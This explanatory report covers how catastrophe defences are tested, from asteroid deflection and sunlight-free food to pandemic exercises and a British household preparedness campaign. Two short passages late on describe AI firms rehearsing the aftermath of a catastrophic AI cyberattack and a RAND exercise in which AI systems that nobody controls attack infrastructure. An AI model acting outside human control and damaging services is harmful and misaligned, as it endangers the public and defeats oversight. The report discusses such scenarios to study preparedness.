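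Funders and grantees in this field mostly report on their own work, and outside checks are uncommon. But The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published Bates's *Evaluation 1* (2023) of the paper, followed by an *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023). Reviewers can examine the reasoning but can't supply the missing data. The easiest input to improve is probably the share of the loss that preparation would avert, because researchers can make the food and measure its cost and how quickly production could grow.

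## Physical tests: asteroid deflection, food without sunlight, and refuges

Engineers can test some other defences as directly as they can test food production, and they have made the most progress with asteroids. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's position decades ahead, and in 2022 NASA deliberately changed the path of one.

### Finding asteroids early enough

Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night, and software picks out points of light that move against the stars. Astronomers follow each new object for days or weeks, calculate its orbit and project it forward to see whether it could hit the Earth. They have found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. By 2025 they had found fewer than half of those at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region.

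Many of the undiscovered asteroids are dark, or approach from the direction of the Sun, where ground telescopes can't observe. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find them in infrared, because even dark asteroids glow in infrared when warmed by sunlight. Space Launch Now's *NEO Surveyor* shows technicians inspecting the telescope's sunshade in July 2026. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027, the same date it gave in February 2025.

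### Moving an asteroid

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) tried the simplest method of deflecting an asteroid, which is to crash a spacecraft into it. On 26 September 2022 a craft of about 570 kg hit Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres wide, at about 22,500 km/h. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither was a danger to Earth.

NASA chose a pair of asteroids because astronomers could measure the result from the ground. The pair dims slightly whenever one asteroid passes through the other's shadow, and the timing of these eclipses gives the length of the orbit. Before the impact, an orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes. The spacecraft hit Dimorphos head-on and slowed it, so it dropped into a smaller orbit that takes less time.

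The DART impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes, give or take one, according to *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and colleagues, 2023). Two methods, one based on the eclipses alone and one that added radar, gave the same answer. Later observations refined the figure to 33.24 minutes (*A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos*, 2026). If Dimorphos had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, its orbit should have become only about seven minutes shorter, but an impact also throws rubble back the way the spacecraft came, and the recoil pushes the asteroid further. Simulations before the test allowed for a change of over 40 minutes.

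The change in speed was still tiny, about 2.7 millimetres a second. For a small push along a circular orbit, the percentage change in the period is three times the percentage change in speed. Thirty-three minutes is about 4.6% of the old period, so Dimorphos's speed changed by about 1.5% from roughly 17 centimetres a second.

How much of this came from recoil depends on the asteroid's mass, which *New Post-DART Collision Period for the Didymos System* (2023) estimates at 4 to 5 million tonnes. Without recoil, the spacecraft's momentum would have changed the asteroid's speed by 0.7 to 0.9 millimetres a second, so recoil made the push three or four times as large. Dividing 33 minutes by the expected seven gives a higher figure, nearly five, because the seven minutes rested on earlier assumptions about the spacecraft and its target. Engineers need a better figure for the effect of recoil before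 they can predict what the same impact would do to another asteroid.

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Hera spacecraft to get one. Hera reached the pair in November 2026 and photographed the damage from about 30 kilometres away. It found a crater the size of a stadium, according to 24 Канал's *В 2022 году человечество протаранило астероид* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. One side of Dimorphos is flattened, the rest looks much as it did before, and the asteroid now tumbles chaotically. Scientists had disagreed about whether Hera would find a crater, a change of shape or no visible change. In ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid*, Sabina Raducan, who simulated the impact, predicted that Hera would find no crater because it had probably grown to take in the whole body.

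Hera also found hundreds of boulders around the pair, which may be debris from the impact. Hera had not yet measured the mass when ESA presented these findings. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) describes six months of further work, in which two small satellites will study the surface and interior.

### Larger asteroids and shorter notice

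DART showed that a spacecraft can find a small asteroid, hit it at high speed and change its orbit. A real deflection would also need enough time for the asteroid to drift off course. If its speed along its orbit changes slightly, the distance between the asteroid and where it would have been grows at about three times that change. A change of 2.7 millimetres a second moves it roughly 250 kilometres a year. To turn a direct hit into a near miss, the asteroid has to shift by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, so one spacecraft like DART would have to hit an asteroid like Dimorphos about 25 years before the collision was due.

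Larger asteroids are much harder to deflect, because mass grows with the cube of the diameter. A one-kilometre asteroid of similar density has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, and a three-kilometre one about 8,000 times. Engineers could use heavier spacecraft, send several, or set off a nuclear explosion near the asteroid, but nobody has tested any of these. A solid asteroid might also recoil differently from a loose pile of rubble like Dimorphos.

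DART also did not have to deal with a surprise. Astronomers had been observing the asteroid pair since 2003, and NASA chose it partly because it was easy to reach.

### The alert over 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and within about a day astronomers had identified a possible collision with Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. The alert was still the best test so far of the system that would have to deal with a larger asteroid.

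Two international groups had agreed in advance what to do. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and the centres that calculate orbits, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to advise on missions. SMPAG's *Meeting #23 (Oct 2024)* (2024) traces their thresholds to a 2017 UN document.

| Threshold | Agreed action | What happened in 2025 |
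|---|---|---|
| Over 1% chance of impact, wider than about 10 m | IAWN notifies the UN, which tells its member states | First notification on 29 January, at 1.3% |
| Over 1% within 50 years, wider than 50 m | SMPAG considers space missions | Meetings on 31 January and 5 February |
| Chance rises above 10% | IAWN notifies the UN again | Never reached |
| Chance falls back below 1% | IAWN notifies the UN again | Final notification in late February |

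This was the first notification IAWN had ever sent. It went out after three separate centres calculated that the chance of an impact was above 1%, according to IAWN (2025). SMPAG decided at its February meeting that recommending a mission would be premature, and planned to reconsider when the asteroid faded from view in the spring.

The impact probability kept rising until it reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). It fell to 1.5% a day later and to 0.28% after the next night's observations. Within days it was 0.004%.

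When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth, astronomers expect its estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse. Suppose that its possible positions on the day are spread evenly along a line a million kilometres long that passes through the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. Better observations might shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres with the Earth still on it, which would raise the chance to 3%. If further observations then rule out the part of the line that crosses the Earth, the chance falls to zero. (The real range of positions was less even.) Someone who saw only the rising percentage could think that the danger was growing, when astronomers were learning more about where the asteroid would be.

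The crucial observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 nearly came too late. By the time IAWN sent its notification, only larger telescopes could still measure the asteroid usefully, and a full moon then stopped work for about a week. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, credit the fall in impact probability to observations made in the second half of February, mostly with some of the largest telescopes on Earth. IAWN divided the scarce observing time to avoid duplicate work but kept enough overlap to check results. In less than six months, 63 stations reported 504 observations.

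A small chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon and throw debris at satellites. De Wit, Burdanov and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, using new images that the James Webb Space Telescope took in February 2026.

If the doubt had lasted, governments would have faced a harder decision. Ground telescopes could not see the asteroid again until mid-2028. Barbee (2025), who studied possible missions in case it was going to hit the Moon, found that the best time to launch a scouting mission was late 2028, which left about three years to build it. Anyone who waited for the ground telescopes would have had only months to build it. Governments would have needed to pay for a spacecraft while the asteroid was still very likely to miss, and none of the thresholds in the table commits anyone to do that. The alert showed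 that the warning system works, but we don't know whether anyone would have funded a mission.

### How much food a dark sky would take away

Nobody can darken the sky as a test, so estimates of famine after a nuclear war come from linked computer models. Researchers choose how much soot rises from burning cities into the upper atmosphere and simulate the effect on temperature, rain and sunlight. They then simulate how crops and fish would respond, and work out how many people the remaining food could keep alive. Some results are as follows:

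| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Fall in food energy from crops | People killed directly | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 7% over the first five years | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | About 90% in the third and fourth years | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last row represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. All three scenarios assume a world of 6.7 billion people in which countries stop trading food and people eat half the grain that now goes to livestock.

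With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. Famine at that scale would depend largely on trade and distribution. With 150 million tonnes, even equal sharing would not be enough, and people would need other kinds of food.

Researchers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates of over two billion and over five billion deaths, but also cites another team whose models predict less soot and a narrower spread. Recent forest fires provide some physical evidence for the famine models. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, warmed, rose high into the atmosphere and stayed there for months, as the models assume soot would after a war. But those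 fires released at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the mildest war scenario, and forests burn differently from cities.

### Four substitutes

Farmers grow seaweed by tying young plants or cuttings to ropes near the surface of the sea, which would cool less than the land. They harvest the crop some weeks or months later and dry it. They already grow tens of millions of tonnes a year, mostly in Asia, but most of that weight is water, so eating all of it would supply well under 1% of the energy that humanity needs. Seaweed can also contain so much iodine that eating large amounts is unsafe. People have farmed seaweed on a large scale, but researchers have only modelled the expansion needed after a war.

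Moving cool-weather crops towards the tropics requires no new technology. Potatoes, barley and wheat could grow where rice and maize had failed, if it stayed warm enough and still rained. Governments would have to choose crops for the new climate, ship seed to farmers who may never have grown them, and repeat this as conditions changed. These crops already grow on a huge scale in normal sunlight, but nobody has tested moving them in a single season, with less light and perhaps little fuel. Seed may be the first bottleneck, because hungry people may already have eaten the grain and potatoes needed for planting.

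Wood and straw are largely cellulose, a long chain of glucose units that people can't digest. To make sugar from it, a factory grinds the material, loosens the fibres with heat and acid, cuts the chains with enzymes, and purifies the sugar. Companies have built commercial plants that do most of this to make fuel, and several closed because the process was too expensive or unreliable. In a famine the expense would matter less, but unreliability and the supply of enzymes and electricity would still be problems. Researchers have proposed quickly converting paper mills to make edible sugar, but have mainly studied this with models.

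Some bacteria can live on methane or hydrogen. A company feeds them the gas in a tank, along with oxygen and a source of nitrogen, then separates, heats and dries the cells to make a powder that is mostly protein. Commercial factories already make these powders, mainly for animal feed. A factory producing 20,000 tonnes a year is large for this industry, and if 70% of its output is protein, it could meet the protein needs of about 750,000 people. Supplying everyone would take roughly 10,000 such factories, so this method could help in the later years of a famine but would come too late for the first winter.

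Other ideas are at a much earlier stage. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* describes screening a red maple leaf concentrate for toxins in a laboratory. Such screening helps researchers decide which leaves to study further, well before anyone can recommend eating them.

People also need more than energy and protein. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* combines resilient foods into balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. It relies on climate models and notes that how much industry and trade would survive is very uncertain. That uncertainty is probably the weakest point in the case for factory-made food, since a war that darkened the sky would also destroy many factories, ports and power stations. Cool-weather crops and seaweed depend less on industry and more on boats, seed and labour.

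An inexpensive pilot could settle some of this. If a paper company converted one production line to make food and timed the work, planners would have a measured figure for how soon food would start to arrive, which is now one of their most important guesses.

### Islands as refuges

Some places might keep enough sunlight and warmth for ordinary farming, so people there would not need a purpose-built refuge. The ocean keeps islands milder, and their remoteness makes their borders easier to close. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would fare in global catastrophes, reports that researchers often pick large islands such as New Zealand and Australia as candidates. Small islands do worse because they are exposed to tsunamis and rising seas and rarely have self-sufficient economies.

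The Southern Hemisphere has a further advantage in a nuclear winter, since most of the likely targets are in the north. Its advantage for volcanic eruptions is only mild. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* reports that about 60% of a large set of past eruptions counted in one ice-core study were in the Northern Hemisphere, but Tambora itself, in Indonesia, lies south of the equator.

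In the famine models, Australia has more food per person than most countries even after the largest war. This result depends heavily on wheat, which supplies almost half of Australians' food energy once trade stops. The models also treat each country as a whole and leave out the refugees who would probably arrive.

New Zealand exports a great deal of food, mostly from grazing animals, but grows far fewer frost-resistant crops. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* assumes that a nuclear war ends all the country's trade, and finds that current production of these crops could not feed the whole population. Farmers would have to plant more of them, which takes seed, machinery and diesel.

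Diesel is the most obvious gap. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its petrol and diesel, so if imports stopped, tractors and milk lorries would stop once the stored fuel ran out. Farmers could make biodiesel from rapeseed if someone had built the presses and set aside the seed beforehand. The country also imports most of its medicines and farm machinery. People who need insulin couldn't wait for a local factory to be built, and a harvester may be unusable because one bearing can't be replaced. Ranking islands by climate and food alone therefore overstates how ready they are. New Zealand has many of the natural advantages of a refuge but would need stocks and workshops to use them.

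### What the seed vault secures

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in frozen ground on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, keeps duplicates of seeds from genebanks, the institutions that preserve crop varieties. It opened in 2008 and held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). A genebank that loses its seeds in a fire or flood can request the duplicates it stored there.

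The seed vault has worked once in a real emergency. According to ThePrint, it was essential to rebuilding collections damaged in the Syrian war between 2015 and 2019. Scientists took seeds out and grew them to restore what had been lost, but aircraft, laboratories and farms elsewhere were still working.

The vault would be almost useless as a food store or as a supply of seed for planting large areas. A typical sample contains about 500 seeds, so the whole collection holds some 700 million. If they were all wheat, they would be enough to sow roughly 200 hectares, about one large farm. Plant breeders could use them to recover a lost variety or to develop crops for a changed climate, but they would need several seasons to multiply the seed before farmers had any. Survivors would also have to reach the Arctic and find someone with the authority to open the vault.

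### Strength of test and breadth of use

Asteroid defence has the strongest tests. Astronomers have measured the effect of a full-scale deflection, and people have handled a real alert by agreed rules. Food without sunlight comes second, because producers already make large amounts of some of the foods, but nobody has shown that they could expand production fast enough after a catastrophe. Refuges come last, although the seed vault has done its narrower job. No island has had to run for years without imported fuel and medicine, and the evidence that one could is almost entirely indirect.

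As preparation for an unnamed threat, these measures rank in nearly the reverse order. A spacecraft like DART is useful only against asteroids and comets, whereas resilient food helps whenever sunlight is blocked, and protein grown on gas would also help if a disease destroyed the main crops. An island with its own food, fuel and medicines could be a refuge in both cases, and in a pandemic if it closed its borders in time. Those supplies would also be useful in an ordinary shipping crisis, so New Zealand could justify buying them without deciding which catastrophe to expect.

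## Emergency exercises: what rehearsals reveal and what is done afterwards

Officials rehearse emergencies to find gaps that physical tests rarely reveal, such as nobody knowing who may release a stock of diesel or insulin. They bring together the people who would be in charge, describe an emergency and ask what they would do.

### How an exercise runs

The organisers of a tabletop exercise decide what they want to test and write a scenario around it. Suppose a county wants to know whether its hospitals could keep running through a long power cut. At 9.00 the facilitator tells the players that the region lost power an hour ago, and they discuss what to do first. New information arrives at set times. At 10.30 a hospital reports that its generator has fuel for eight hours, and at 11.00 the supplier reveals that it has promised the same tanker of diesel to two hospitals. The players may discover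 that they disagree about who should decide which hospital gets it. Observers take notes, everyone discusses what went wrong, and the organisers write an after-action report. A good report lists who will fix each fault and by what date.

In a tabletop exercise, players might discuss sending diesel to a hospital, but nobody moves any. In a live drill, a driver takes the tanker there and tries to connect it, and might find that the hose doesn't fit. Live drills cost more and usually cover fewer decisions, but they show how long tasks take. Many large exercises fall between the two. Players work from their own offices and send each other real messages and requests, but the patients and supplies are imaginary.

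Four large exercises of the past decade show what rehearsals tend to reveal. The asteroid exercise was only a tabletop discussion, while in the other three people also worked through their usual channels.

| Exercise | Date | Players | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus (UK) | 18–20 October 2016 | About 950 people from central government, the health service, eight local areas and six prisons | An influenza pandemic in its seventh week that could infect half the population |
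| Crimson Contagion (US) | January to August 2019 | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and many hospitals, tribes and companies | A new influenza from China that makes 110 million Americans ill and kills 586,000 |
| Planetary defence exercise (US) | 2–3 April 2024 | Nearly 100 people from American agencies and foreign partners | An asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in 2038 |
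| Pegasus (UK) | 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 | About 6,000 professionals in each phase | A new enterovirus from a fictional island |

### Cygnus and its 22 lessons

The official report on Cygnus concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. For example, hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care homes and home carers could take them. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, later told the public inquiry into COVID-19 that during the exercise he had been asked to approve emptying intensive care wards so that their staff could save more people elsewhere. He refused, so the exercise was useful in revealing, before a real pandemic, that the plan depended on an order a minister wouldn't give.

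The report listed 22 detailed lessons under four broad ones. The broad lessons were that officials should write a single document on how the whole government would run its response, prepare changes to the law, find out how the public would react, and make sure services such as social care could expand quickly.

The legal work went furthest. Officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. According to the UK government (2026), this became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, though the draft lacked some of the powers that ministers later needed. The government also set up a group to advise on ethical questions such as who should get scarce treatment.

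Much of the rest was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. In June 2020, the government counted only eight of the 22 lessons as fully dealt with. Plans to expand social care were still incomplete. Cygnus had also led to a recommendation to study the wider effects of closing schools, but the education department had no plan for mass closures when they came in March 2020. Work was delayed partly because officials moved to preparing for a no-deal Brexit, and the board in charge of pandemic work did not meet for about a year from late 2018. In 2025, nearly nine years after Cygnus, the Cabinet Office produced a new document on how central government would run a pandemic response.

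The Cygnus report was also secret until a newspaper obtained it in May 2020, so for three years almost nobody outside government could ask how work on fixing the problems it identified was going.

### Crimson Contagion

The American players had trouble working out who was in charge. The Department of Health and Human Services was meant to lead, but it lacked clear legal authority and money to direct the other agencies, and its role overlapped with FEMA's. States didn't know where to send requests for supplies, or sent them in different formats. Players also realised that American factories couldn't make enough masks, needles and other equipment, and that imports might stop.

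Very little of this could be fixed in time. The department had a draft report in October 2019, about three months before doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. President Trump had signed an order in September to modernise influenza vaccine production, but it didn't settle who would lead a response or where masks would come from. The value of an exercise depends partly on luck, because agencies need a few years without an emergency to fix the problems they find, though Britain had three such years after Cygnus and used them poorly.

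### An asteroid with 14 years' warning

NASA's 2024 exercise gave players far more time. The invented asteroid was somewhere between 60 and 800 metres wide, and telescopes could not observe it for the next seven months because it was passing behind the Sun. The players could wait for better data or start work on a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid. Many wanted the spacecraft, but doubted that politicians would pay for it while the asteroid might still miss Earth.

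They also found that no government had a defined process for deciding on such a mission, that agencies weren't ready to build one quickly, and that nobody had a detailed plan for managing the disaster if the asteroid hit. When the real alert over 2024 YR4 began less than nine months later, there was still no rule about who would pay for an early mission.

### Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus was Britain's first pandemic exercise of its kind in nearly a decade. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* classes it as Tier 1, the level at which ministers take part and the government opens its emergency briefing rooms. All of England's local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and other local bodies, were due to take part. The COVID-19 inquiry had found that earlier exercises did not adequately consider local government.

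Each of the three days covered one stage of the pandemic: emergence, containment and mitigation. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately chose something unlike previous pandemics.

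The full findings are due in the winter of 2026, but the pandemic strategy of March 2026 already includes some early ones. Players needed clearer rules on who makes which decisions, especially in local areas. Departments also had to agree on which workers should get protective equipment first. Officials plan to:

- rewrite the guidance for local responders and revise the list of critical workers
- publish principles for sharing out scarce tests, vaccines and protective equipment
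- test the plans for distributing protective equipment at least once a year
- finish a draft law covering every route of transmission by March 2027

These are promises, and the yearly test is the most convincing because a second rehearsal will show whether the repair worked. The finding about unclear roles is discouraging because it resembles what officials learned from Cygnus. It was also foreseeable. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that seventeen local forums had complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources after Exercise Solaris, a tabletop rehearsal held to prepare for Pegasus.

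Peers raised two further problems in the House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. They said that local forums now understood their roles better but had no money to keep the staff they had trained, and that the exercise took place on separate days spread over six weeks, whereas a real pandemic wears people down without a break. The minister replied that exercises are partly meant to ensure that processes are in place and people know each other, and that the organisers had used focus groups and other methods to make this one as realistic as possible. Three separate days are still little evidence of how the same teams would perform in the tenth week of a pandemic. The government had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026.

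### AI companies and "the day after"

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, according to Ya Libnan's copy of the article, *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026).

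OpenAI confirmed part of this. A spokesperson said its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and that the company doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The rest comes from people Axios didn't name, including the claim that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* repeat the story but add no independent evidence.

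Axios reports that much of the planning concerns how the public and politicians would react. The companies expect anger at their leaders and attempts in Congress to shut AI down, and their main effort is to educate members of Congress beforehand. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to influence the proposals that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

Some of this could be useful to the public. Britain's draft influenza bill saved time in 2020, and lawmakers who have never thought about an AI emergency may write a bad law in a hurry. But civil servants drafted the British bill, whereas an AI company that helps write emergency rules has an interest in keeping them light. Political planning also doesn't restore a water supply. OpenAI's statement is broad enough to include technical rehearsals, such as stopping a model or warning a power company, but it gives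 no scenarios, participants or findings, so outsiders can't judge what the company has learned.

### Published games about AI

Researchers have been more open about their own games. In Intelligence Rising, which grew out of work at the University of Cambridge, players represent governments and AI companies and choose policies and research over several rounds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw in 43 of these games. Races between the players made the imagined world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The designers wrote the rules that determine how fast AI advances and what goes wrong, so the games are better evidence of how people negotiate under pressure than of what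 will happen.

RAND has run exercises closer to an emergency. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, players act as the American president's senior security advisers during damaging cyberattacks by AI systems, without knowing who, if anyone, is behind them. Much of the response depended on who was responsible, because advisers who suspect a foreign government think about deterrence and retaliation, which are useless against an AI system that nobody controls. The players needed technical experts who could investigate quickly, and ways to keep services running in the meantime.

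### What a successful exercise can prove

A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. Suppose that an agency which is ready for a pandemic has a 95% chance of doing well in an exercise, and an unready one has a 70% chance, because the scenario is familiar and everyone knew the date. Someone who began by thinking the agency equally likely to be ready or unready should raise the chance that it is ready only to about 58% after a good performance. After a bad one, they should lower it to about 14%. (The percentages are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever unready agencies usually pass.)

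Exercises work well for finding faults that people can discover by talking, such as two agencies that both think they are in charge or a contact list full of people who have left. They are much worse for testing readiness for anything the designer left out. Players joined Cygnus in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic, so they had little reason to discuss tracing the first cases. Eight months earlier, Britain had held Alice, a small tabletop exercise on a coronavirus. Its players discussed quarantine and protective equipment, but influenza remained the main basis for planning.

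Changing the disease each time helps somewhat. Pegasus used an enterovirus. allAfrica's *Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026) describes the World Health Organization's Exercise Polaris II, in which 26 countries and territories responded to a fictional bacterium in April 2026. But both exercises simulated outbreaks, so every health official who took part knew roughly what kind of emergency to expect. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticises British plans for treating emergencies one at a time, when several could happen together or trigger one another.

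### Hiding the cause

To test general capacity, an exercise designer can start from the damage instead of the threat. The exercise might test whether a region can feed people when electricity and card payments have failed. Players learn that shops have closed, phones work only in some places and nobody at the main food depot is answering. The designer doesn't tell them whether the cause is a storm, a hostile government or a faulty AI system.

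The early information has to fit several possible causes. The designer can prepare three and pick one at random once the exercise starts, so that nobody can tell the players in advance. Observers then time tasks that are needed whatever the cause, such as finding out how much food is in the region, choosing someone to ration it and reaching people who have no phone. Halfway through, the designer can take away something the players depend on, perhaps the official who has made every decision so far. A witness to the UK Parliament recommended asking teams what they would do if an event were five or ten times worse, which is an easy way to find where a plan fails.

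Hiding the cause from the players has a drawback, because some of the right actions depend on it. People should keep apart in a pandemic, but may need to gather in one heated building during a power cut. The designer should therefore also record how soon the players identify the threat, and whether they do anything harmful before then.

The exercise designer still has to imagine the damage, and could miss a kind that nobody has thought of. But there are far fewer kinds of damage than causes, so a few exercises on lost power, lost food supplies and unsafe human contact would cover a large share of the usual list of threats. Part of the work doesn't need a scenario. For example, an emergency planner can ring every number on the contact list late on a Sunday night and count how many people answer.

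## Do appeals to prepare make people act? Experiments, surveys and sales figures

Ministers can order officials to take part in an exercise, but households can ignore an appeal to prepare. Researchers have studied for decades what makes people act on warnings. In October 2026 the British government asked the whole country to store three days of food and water, which provided a very large real-world case to study.

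### Danger or instructions

For *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards* (2012), Wood, Mileti and colleagues analysed telephone interviews with 3,300 American households. Interviewers asked what advice people had received about preparing for disasters, whether they had seen others prepare, and what they had done themselves. Households had done more if they had received advice on particular actions or had seen other people take them. People's knowledge, their belief that the actions would work, and "milling" (talking a warning over and looking for more information before acting) seemed to explain part of this link. Wood and colleagues concluded that appeals to prepare should put less emphasis on the danger and more on what to do about it.

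A survey like this can't establish whether the advice or the preparation came first. Someone who has just bought a torch may remember advice about torches better than someone who hasn't, and households were not randomly assigned to receive either a message about danger or a list of actions.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees which message. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, on fear appeals, which are messages that describe the harm people may suffer if they don't act. The effect size, *d*, is the difference in average score between people who saw the fear appeal and people who didn't, divided by the usual spread of scores. The last column converts *d* into the chance that a random person who saw the appeal scores higher than a random person who didn't, which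 would be 50% if the appeal had no effect.

| Messages | *d* | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 58% |
| Fear appeals that also told people they could act, or that acting would work | 0.43 | 62% |
| Fear appeals without this assurance | 0.21 | 56% |

So the assurance roughly doubled the effect, but it was still modest. Fear appeals also worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones. Buying an emergency kit is in between, because the food and batteries eventually have to be replaced.

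Other psychologists think that fear without advice does even less. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) looked only at experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's confidence that they could deal with it. They found that a more frightening message had an effect only when people felt able to act. Tannenbaum and colleagues included many more experiments, but these often measured attitudes or intentions, and many dealt with health habits such as smoking. The two teams disagree about whether a frightening message without advice has a weak effect or none, but neither gives much reason to send one.

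Lindell and Perry's Protective Action Decision Model helps to explain why. In their account, people must first notice and understand a warning. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they must act now. If they can't answer one of these questions, they look for more information and may stop there. They judge each option by how well it would protect them, what else it is good for, and how much money, effort, skill and help from others it needs. Even someone who has decided to act may lack money, or a car to get to the shops.

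Buying a tin of beans does well by these standards because it is cheap and the family can eat the beans even if no disaster happens. A call to "prepare for a global catastrophe" does badly because it gives people no options to compare, even if they believe it.

People who have experienced harmful weather consistently see more risk from it, but they also feel better prepared in only some countries, according to the University of Leeds' *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready* (2026). The paper draws on an international poll and about 15 years of the university's own studies.

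### Nine years of coloured alerts

From 2002 to 2011, the United States used the Homeland Security Advisory System to warn of terrorist threats without telling the public what to do. The system had five levels, from green (low) to red (severe). Federal agencies were supposed to have measures ready for each level, so a change of colour could prompt them to act. For everyone else, a move from yellow to orange meant that the danger had risen from "elevated" to "high", often without any information about where or when an attack might come.

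The government never lowered the national alert level below yellow. It kept air travel at orange from August 2006 until the system ended, so travellers who heard about the orange alert in 2010 learned nothing new.

In February 2003, US officials raised the terrorism alert level to orange and advised families to keep duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against a chemical or biological attack. Shoppers cleared the shelves of some hardware shops. Few of them were ever likely to need a sealed room, so a clear instruction can get people to act whether or not the action is sensible.

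A review group appointed by the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, reported in 2009 that the public had little confidence in the colour-coded alerts. In April 2011 the department replaced them with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend steps for the public and carry an expiry date. By December 2015 it had issued none of these because the threshold was so high, and it introduced a less specific bulletin on general trends in terrorism. Officials who know only that the danger has risen must either say something vague or stay silent, unless they can recommend an action that makes sense whatever the threat is.

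### What Be Ready asked for

The British government used that third approach in its Be Ready campaign, which began on 22 October 2026. It left the threat and the date open, with severe weather and cyberattacks only as examples, but it specified who should act (every household that could afford to) and what they should do. Beament, in *Third of UK parents would struggle to afford stocking up for emergencies*, sets out the checklist:

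- three litres of drinking water per person per day for three days, and more for cooking and washing
- food that needs no cooking, with a tin opener
- hand sanitiser and wet wipes
- a torch, spare batteries, blankets and warm clothes
- a power bank for a phone, and a battery or wind-up radio
- some cash

The campaign also asks people who may need extra help to join the Priority Services Register, a free list that utility companies use during power cuts and water failures. According to the Cabinet Office, emergency services can give more attention to those who need help when more households can manage alone.

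Hardly any of this was new. The government had published household advice since May 2024, and LBC listed three days of bottled water and ready-to-eat food at the time. By the spring of 2026, only 14% of adults said they had visited the official website. Precise instructions may be necessary, but people also have to see them. The new campaign had a new name, ministers on television, more than 500 partner organisations and three years to run.

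### What shoppers bought

The best evidence of what people did comes from Worldpanel by Numerator, a firm that tracks grocery purchases. It compared the ten days after the launch with the same period in 2025. The National Wales' *Sales of tinned food and bottled water jump after 'Be Ready' campaign* (2026) gives the sums:

| Goods | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinned and jarred goods | £58.2 million | £79.5 million | 37% |
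| Bottled water | £13.6 million | £22.8 million | 67% |
| Hand sanitiser | £497,000 | £908,000 | 83% |

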